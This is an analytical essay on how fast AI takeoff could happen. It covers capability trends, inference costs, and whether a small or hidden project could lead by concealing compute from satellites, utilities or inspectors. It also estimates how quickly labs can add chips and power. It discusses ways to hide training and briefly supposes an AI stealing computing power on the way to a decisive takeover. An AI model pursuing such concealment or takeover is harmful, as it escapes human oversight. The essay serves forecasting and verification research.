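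The speed-up looks real, but reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress on the ECI to early 2024, months before o1 was released. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doubled the longest time horizon that June, was not a reasoning model. Fitted break dates are imprecise, and labs were already using other kinds of reinforcement learning, but something else probably helped start the faster trend.

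Reinforcement learning did not cause a leap in ability when labs scaled it up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the premise that ability will jump suddenly, because reinforcement learning was a major new method with plenty of room to grow, and ability still rose over many months.

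It is less clear how far the faster pace extends beyond checkable work. METR's older tasks resemble the exercises used in training because they are self-contained and a program can score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

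*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on real work inside two frontier labs. Extending the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and four months is a short period for measuring growth. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as the length of job that a lab can hand over to AI.

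### Will the faster pace last?

In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Two years of doublings every 3.5 months instead of seven would leave time horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend. Growth would then return to the old rate from a higher level. This kind of acceleration would be fairly harmless in a sudden-takeover scenario, because it would end once a backlog of gains was used up.

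The prediction had some early support. One commenter noticed that horizons at an 80% success rate seemed to have returned to their old slope after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise found Claude Opus 4.6 on or slightly below the 80% trend, and proposed the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a test. A horizon of about 6 hours would mean six months of progress in two months, but METR measured a horizon only about half that long.

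Later results count against a slowdown in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's January tasks. At one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached about 17 hours a year later. Faisal's article reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the doubling time over the year was about four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and such estimates can be rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which was measured at about 12 hours. But the ECI also stayed on its faster trend through August.

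Easy increases in reinforcement learning compute had probably ended well before that, at least at some labs. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Frontier labs rarely publish how they divide compute between the two, so outsiders can't tell exactly when each lab reached that point. If xAI was typical, the industry kept up the faster pace for a year after the easy increases ended.

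AI doing research may since have taken over from reinforcement learning as the main cause of faster progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing research. The boost from reinforcement learning could be fading even while overall progress speeds up. Outsiders can't separate the two effects, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

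The blog post was wrong about 2026 but could still be right about 2027. Even a boost that fades would be some evidence about how hard AI research is. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, giving reinforcement learning as the example, and treats this as slight evidence that extra research effort produces more progress than expected.

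### More releases, smaller steps

New models now appear so often that progress can feel faster than it is. The table lists major releases by three companies. A gap is the time between consecutive releases by the same company, and it counts toward the year in which it ended. The last column gives the median gap.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-3.5 (Mar 2022) | none | PaLM (Apr 2022) | 22 months |
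| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov) | Claude (Mar), Claude 2 (Jul), Claude 2.1 (Nov) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (Dec) | 7.5 months |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (Sep) | Claude 3 (Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun, new version Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec) | 4 months |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep), Opus 4.5 (Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov) | 3 months |
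| Jan–Apr 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb), GPT-5.4 (Mar), GPT-5.5 (Apr) | Opus 4.6 (Feb), Opus 4.7 (Apr) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb) | 2 months |

The first figure is based on a single gap between releases, and the last is biased low because it includes only gaps that had ended by April. Which releases count as major is also partly subjective. Counting gets harder after April because by autumn the companies were selling several lines of models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

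Reinforcement learning makes frequent releases easier, because a lab can train an existing model further instead of waiting months for a new pretraining run. But more frequent releases don't by themselves mean a steeper ECI slope. At 15.5 ECI points a year, a company gains about 10 points per release if it releases a model every eight months, and about 2.6 if it releases one every two months. The typical gap between releases halved from 2024 to early 2026, while the ECI's slope hardly changed.

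Faster releases can also make progress temporarily appear to accelerate. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the model was already seven months old when the public saw it. If a lab cuts that delay to two months, outsiders see a one-time gain of five months of progress. While the delay is shrinking, the lab's released models improve faster than its internal ones.

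### Does the cost of reasoning slow takeoff?

Long reasoning gives some support to the gradualists, because it makes top performance expensive to run. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. To reach 88%, it used 172 times as much compute, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. An AI that does research could have the same problem. In the earlier invented example, the chips that trained a model could run 70,000 copies of it. If each task took 100 times as many tokens, those copies would do only as much work as 700 did before. The first AI to match a top researcher might therefore be too expensive to run in large numbers, in which case the feedback loop would start slowly.

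The first of two problems with this argument is that labs have a lot of chips. Todd estimates that an H100, a common AI chip that rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. A lab with 100,000 of them could run a million. Even if a better model needed 100 times as much compute per task, the lab could run 10,000, which is probably still more than the research staff of any frontier lab.

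Second, the price of a given level of performance falls very quickly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same puzzles for $11.64 each, nearly 400 times cheaper than the o3 preview a year before. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. Prices include profit margins, and developers can tune cheap models to well-known tests, so the fall in real costs may be smaller. Chips don't always get cheaper, either. Todd reports that the rental price of compute rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually.

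Suppose the first AI able to replace a top researcher costs 100 times too much to run widely. If costs fell at the median rate, it would become affordable in about 14 months, and at the slowest rate in about 25. Running costs could therefore delay a takeoff that would otherwise last days or weeks, but they would matter much less to one lasting two years. The delay would be shorter if the few copies a lab could afford worked on making the next ones cheaper.

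## Could a small or hidden project get there first?

In the older scenario, a few programmers find a key insight about intelligence and run the result on a computer they already own. Such a project would buy nothing conspicuous and employ almost nobody, so outsiders would have no reason to look at it. Frontier training since 2020 has instead involved conspicuous purchases and many employees.

### What a frontier model takes

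The compute used to train a leading model has grown about 3,000-fold in six years, or roughly fourfold a year.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | over $100 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 10²⁷ | about $700 million |

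Epoch AI estimated the first three compute figures, and the fourth is Greenblatt's guess. The costs are harder to compare. The cloud company Lambda estimated GPT-3's, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave GPT-4's, and Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's. The fourth cost is based on Parshall (2026), who calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 10²⁷ FLOP would keep about 20,000 H100 chips running continuously for two years. That is 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour. A single server with eight H100s would need 5,000 years to do the same computation.

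The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs that Epoch AI tracks, was using the equivalent of 615,000. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

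Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Frontier labs use only a minority of the total, so a newcomer could in principle find enough elsewhere. But even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. A newcomer would also have to rent or buy them, and its supplier would know about the deal.

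Teams have grown too. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credited more than 250 people, not counting the people who built and ran the data centers.

### How well could a large project hide?

A project with enough money might still try to work in secret. Parshall's cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts (MW) around the clock, as much as 26,000 American homes, and fill more than 5,000 square meters. The most obvious way to hide it is to put it behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, because the extra load would be noticeable at a smaller site. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States qualify, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

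Two years is also too slow for a project in a race. Better chips and algorithms keep arriving, so a team that must finish by a certain date can sometimes get more done by starting later. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of d years is worth d × e^(−gd), which is largest when d = 1/g. Parshall gives current rates of improvement as 1.37 times a year for hardware performance per dollar and 3 times a year for algorithms. That makes g 1.41, so no run should last longer than about eight and a half months. The two-year limit applies under a treaty that slows research. Finishing 10²⁷ FLOP in eight and a half months takes about 57,000 H100s and 90 MW.

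Satellites can find buildings of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a classifier for satellite images that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample, mostly from the cooling equipment, and missed all four below that. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis, and nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

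A detectable project may also not have been found yet. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI's researchers locate data centers using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute by December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many smaller ones. An intelligence agency would have much more information to use in its search.

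Tracing chip purchases could miss a large hidden project. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after a determined search. Smuggling is the best evidence that large purchases can stay hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is slightly more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the time. Nobody has shown that one project holds a large share of the smuggled chips, but a government could probably assemble a covert cluster. It could also supply the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, while reactors on some aircraft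 carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Another way to hide is to split the training among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares what it has learned, so slow internet connections are enough. But even 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty households. In British Columbia, cannabis growers who stole electricity ran roughly 4,000 sites of about that size at the peak. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

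Splitting a project across more sites makes each site harder to notice but makes the project as a whole more likely to be discovered. Suppose the project uses m of the N buildings that could hide a site, and inspectors visit k of those N buildings at random. The chance that they miss every site is about (1 − m/N)^k, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3N/m visits. With invented numbers, finding one of 100 sites among 500,000 buildings would take 15,000 visits, and finding one of 1,000 sites would take 1,500. In many of Parshall's scenarios, reaching 95% requires on the order of 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out.

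That estimate assumes that a treaty is in force, that utilities share their data and that the project doesn't generate its own power. Other published estimates also assume a treaty. MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which calls it highly unlikely that a network of tens of thousands of sites could stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit every site and any technician could report the network. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement called Plan A that would let the United States and China inspect each other's data centers. According to *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach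 a decisive strategic advantage.

No such treaty exists, and in the sudden-takeover scenario nobody is looking especially hard for hidden projects. Detection would depend on ordinary commercial curiosity, intelligence agencies and leaks from staff. These would probably be enough to expose a private project on the scale of a frontier lab, because a company that spends billions of dollars on chips has suppliers, lenders and neighbors who could notice. They would be much less likely to expose a project run by a state that controls all three groups.

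### Do cheaper algorithms let small projects catch up?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a university can afford in a few years what only the richest lab can afford today. The table starts from a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 and uses Parshall's rates for chips and algorithms. It assumes that the leader's training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a rate that depends on how fast the leader can add chips and power.

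| Year | Compute to match the best model of 2026 | Cost | Leader's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | $700 million | 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | $170 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $41 million | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | $10 million | 6.4 × 10²⁸ |

In 2029, a team with $10 million could match the best model of 2026. But by then the leader would be training with about 1,700 times as much compute as the team, and would know the same published algorithms. To catch up, the team would need private algorithms that were 1,700 times as efficient. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, that is nearly seven years of the whole field's progress, which the team would have to make alone and in secret.

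The human brain is a reason not to dismiss a small project entirely. By a common estimate, a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over thirty years. That is a thousandth of the compute in a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, which suggests that far more efficient ways of learning exist. A small project could discover one. But frontier labs employ more people to look for such ideas and have far more chips to test them on, and if the idea leaked, a lab could apply it at a thousand times the scale.

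Efficient algorithms matter more when the danger lies at a fixed level of ability. A small group that could build a dangerous hacking system in 2029 might do great harm without being near the lead. *Introducing Plan A* warns that agreements between governments will stop working once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few machines. The danger in these cases comes from many weak actors reaching a threshold, whereas the sudden-takeover scenario requires one actor to pass everyone else, including larger projects that crossed the same threshold years earlier.

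DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Chinese lab was just over a year and a half old when it released R1 in January 2025, and few Westerners outside the field had heard of it six months before that analysis appeared. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the pretrained model behind R1, and many people took this as proof that a small team could now compete with companies spending billions.

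DeepSeek's headline figure of about $5.6 million covers 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, which matches 2,048 chips running for about two months. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and all the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, later estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure. That estimate is uncertain, and the servers were also used for other work.

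Even the $5.6 million largely fit the existing trend in algorithmic progress. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At 3 times a year, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed for GPT-4's ability by a factor of 6.8 in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, but it mostly showed how little compute an older level of ability now needed, since OpenAI had already released o1.

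DeepSeek counts against the strongest form of the argument from cost. An obscure lab got close to the frontier with much less compute than its American rivals, which surprised most outsiders. But it was still a company with thousands of chips, and its methods became widely known because it published them. The prediction that a basement project would take the lead has failed. A well-funded newcomer is more plausible, though it would probably attract attention before it got ahead.

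### Secrecy inside a well-known lab

A large lab can hide how good its best model is much more easily than it can hide a data center. Satellite pictures can reveal how much cooling a building has, but not whether the lab is using the building to answer customers' questions or to train a model far better than anything on sale. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a related objection to plans in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. It argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than supporters of these plans have acknowledged.

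Labs have always had some models that the public did not. OpenAI finished GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and showed o3's results about four months before releasing that model. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts was still unavailable seven weeks later. These cases suggest that a delay of a few months is normal. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, supposes that insiders are working with models the public may not see for a year or two, but offers no measurement to support this.

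The gap in ability is easiest to see when a lab gives a model to outsiders without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 so they could repair their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that it scored 57.2 on a cybersecurity test, compared with 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest public model, and 40.7 for OpenAI's best public model. Hacking was Mythos Preview's strongest area, so its lead in general ability was probably smaller.

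Unreleased models can also hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that somebody looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the old rate of progress. Including the company's internal models rules out that reading and shows the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic let METR examine its data. Otherwise, they could have missed the acceleration, which is the warning sign to watch for in the scenario.

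The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that people at both companies were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

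Mills's sources are anonymous, "far more powerful" is not quantified, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. But the mathematics supports the basic claim. Mills also points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

If the companies start keeping their best models to themselves, the gap will no longer depend on how long it takes to prepare a release. Caution would then produce the arrangement Bostrom worried about, in which a small group controls the most capable system and everyone else has something weaker. Employees have good reasons to want a dangerous model kept off the market, but a lab that doesn't sell its best model can still use it for research.

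The faster AI progresses, the larger the lead a delayed release can hide. At 15.5 ECI points a year, a model withheld for six months is about 8 points ahead of the public one. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, its time horizon is about three times as long. At twice that pace, it would be about nine times as long. If AI sped up AI research enough to make progress ten times as fast, a six-month delay would hide five years of progress at the present rate.

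Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an extreme case of a hidden project getting there first. Under Plan A, companies and countries would stockpile chips during the 2030s while agreeing not to use them to advance AI rapidly. Forethought warns that a project that secretly broke the agreement could have superintelligence within a week, and with it a decisive strategic advantage. The danger depends on the project already owning an enormous stock of chips, and on software good enough to improve itself that quickly.

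Complete secrecy is difficult even for a lab like this, because it has thousands of employees, some of whom talk to reporters, and it wants credit for famous theorems. But Mills's sources conveyed only that something much stronger existed, which is far less than a rival or a government would need to judge how much time it had. A lab could therefore make a decisive advance at a publicly known site while outsiders knew it was ahead but badly misjudged the size of its lead.

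## How quickly can a leader add chips, power and data centers?

A lab that had secretly pulled ahead would immediately want more computing power to run more copies of its best model and to train a better one. Yudkowsky gave the example of a 10,000-fold jump in hardware, but the relevant hardware has since become specialized and scarce, and adding capacity takes at least months.

### From empty land to a working data center

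The world's largest AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's records and its latest estimate show how the site grew:

| Date | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | none (first record of the site) |
| October 19, 2025 | 280,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 560,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 |

The first block of chips was running within eight months. The site took another 13 months to reach its present size, and its computers alone now draw 1,246 MW.

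This is quick for a project of that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 MW). The plan for Colossus 2 was 12 months, at the low end of that range, but it seems to have missed that date. In April 2026, 13 months after the first record, the whole site needed only about 570 to 710 MW, assuming its chips used power at the same rate as today's. That estimate includes cooling and other equipment, which add 20% to 50% to the power that the computers use.

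The stages of construction overlap, so one building can open while others are going up. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI normally assumes it takes 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks of chips and connect the network, or longer if the cooling or power is not yet in place. Builders can save time on the shell. Meta put chips in tents outside its data center in New Albany, Ohio, and expected to finish the tents within a year, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The first five buildings there had taken two to three years each.

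Connecting a site to the electricity grid can take a long time, so some builders generate their own power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* looked at seven American sites in OpenAI's $500 billion building program and found that at least three will have their own natural gas plants. This costs more but avoids the wait. Builders can also save time by reusing an industrial site. The Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on the grid through a substation that already serves a Foxconn plant. Local politics can still prevent such projects, and Epoch AI notes that Lordstown has banned any further data centers.

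Training a model takes more time after the chips are installed. By the earlier estimate of 350 million chip-hours for 10²⁷ FLOP, the first 280,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 would have needed 52 days to train a model on the scale of Claude Mythos Preview. The new site therefore could not have produced such a model before about December 10, 2025, more than nine months after the first record. The full site could now do the same computation in ten days.

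### Making the chips

Making an AI chip mainly requires logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic is the circuits that do the arithmetic, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes on thin silicon discs called wafers. The memory, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supplies data fast enough to keep the logic from sitting idle. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on another piece of silicon.

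Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware installed and earning money, and by late 2025 said "within weeks". A lab at the front of every queue, with a powered building waiting, would therefore need roughly five to seven months to turn a blank wafer into a working chip. It could go faster only by taking chips that were already partly made or on their way to somebody else.

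These times also assume that the factories have room for the order. When they don't, someone has to build a new one, which takes two to three years, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as reported by t.media. The company's recent plans fit that estimate. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced, with production due in the first half of 2028. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on that month's earnings call, adds that TSMC had moved up production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* had reported in the spring that the target was the second half of 2027. Although TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, it brought the Arizona factory forward by months at most.

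A new manufacturing process takes even longer. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing one, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Installing delivered chips | weeks to 3 months |
| Making a chip in an existing factory | about 16 weeks |
| Fitting out a finished building | about 150 days |
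| Construction start to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Building a chip factory | 2 to 3 years |
| Developing a new process and reaching high volume | 5 to 7 years |

### The tightest stage in 2026

Memory is probably the main limit on new capacity in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four companies were using almost the whole supply. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

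The packaging shortage is a useful guide to how quickly such a limit can ease. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew nearly fivefold, but this took two years.

A shortage of logic chips could be the next problem. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs. In principle, AI companies could outbid those buyers and get up to nine times as many wafers without any new factories. But they would still need memory to turn the wafers into AI chips, and Nvidia's next generation will compete for 3-nanometer capacity that is already tight. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to the Chinese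 business outlet Yicai (2026).

Power is the main rival explanation. It delays particular sites, but the national totals look manageable. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of average US power generation. If power were the main constraint everywhere, chips would also pile up in warehouses waiting for sites with electricity. CoreWeave's shorter installation times suggest this isn't happening, although that is only one company.

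Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle either, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026), which used Anthropic's expansion as its test case. But this could change. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page included a projection that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

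### Ways around the wait

The quickest way for a leader to get more research compute is to reassign chips that are already running for its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so cutting off every user would have roughly doubled what its researchers had. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models, so moving all its compute to research would have multiplied research compute by about 1.7.

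A lab could move its customers' chips to research in days, but doing so would be expensive and conspicuous. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by June 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), so a month without customers would have cost it nearly $4 billion. Labs also have little spare capacity to take quietly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that demand exceeds supply even at record spending. A lab could instead take half of its customers' chips and blame a shortage, which people would believe. If customers and researchers had started with equal shares, researchers would then have 1.5 times as many chips as before.

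A lab can also move research compute from experiments to one big training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. That figure is averaged over the year. If the final runs occupied only three months, they used about 38% of research compute during that time and could have been about 2.6 times as large, rather than the ten times that the yearly average suggests. The lab would also have to stop the experiments it uses to decide what to train.

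Renting is slower, but it has already produced large jumps in computing power. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site. That added about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Your AI Reference, citing CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so the owner could take the chips back if Anthropic's progress alarmed it, but not in time to affect a takeoff that lasted a few weeks.

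The world's stock of AI chips limits how much compute a leader can quickly add. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If it had obtained every other AI chip on Earth, its compute would have grown about seven- to tenfold. The same limit would apply to an AI that stole computing power, at least if it needed chips of this kind. Buying a rival would add less, because a company that already has the most compute can at best double it by taking over one competitor.

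Existing chips could also do more work. Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Running at full capacity all the time would increase the work done by at most a quarter to two-thirds, and no operator can eliminate maintenance. Better software has probably helped more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects better use of the hardware, although some of it may come from features of newer chips, such as faster memory.

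If a lab that split its compute evenly between research and customers dropped all its customers, rented a quarter more chips and eliminated all idle time, its researchers would have about three to four times as much compute. That would be a large increase for any lab, and most of it could come within weeks, but the lab couldn't repeat it. It is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in Yudkowsky's example.

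### Hardware and software over the same few weeks

A lab's hardware normally grows quickly by the standards of most industries. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. If a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute, OpenAI's compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3) in six months, and Anthropic's would double. Cheaper chips would raise these figures and higher rents would lower them. A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could double its researchers' compute by dropping all its customers. Growth at Anthropic's rate would take six months to provide the same increase.

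Better algorithms add about as much over the same period. At Parshall's rate of three times a year, six months of software progress are worth another factor of 1.7. The difference is that software has no factory to wait for. The last column below supposes that AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast:

| Period | Chips, growing 4 times a year | Algorithms, improving 3 times a year | Algorithms at ten times that pace |
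|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 243 times |

In a four-week takeoff, normal deliveries would give the leader about 11% more hardware. Almost all of those chips would have been ordered before the takeoff began.

Outsiders can also predict most of the hardware growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected how the largest sites would grow. By late November, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000 H100 equivalents against a projected 1 million, and Microsoft's in Atlanta and Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, were also close to their projections. Meta's Prometheus was late, with 770,000 instead of 1 million. Colossus 2 was near the 1.4 million that SpaceXAI was already aiming for in May. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected that nobody would open a meaningfully bigger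 site until the second half of 2027. These forecasts would miss a hidden site, but it would still need chips from the same few factories.

These lead times make it very unlikely that a surge of new hardware could start a takeoff lasting weeks, though new hardware might still come near the end of one. A defender of the sudden-takeover scenario could object that these are human lead times, and that a vastly more capable AI might design a better factory, build it with robots, or replace silicon with the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky had in mind. But the AI would first have to become that capable on the chips it already had.

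The limits are much looser for a takeoff lasting a year or two. At current rates, a leader would multiply its hardware by 3 to 16 over that time. The top of that range will get harder to sustain because OpenAI and Anthropic have been outgrowing the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute, while new capacity sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

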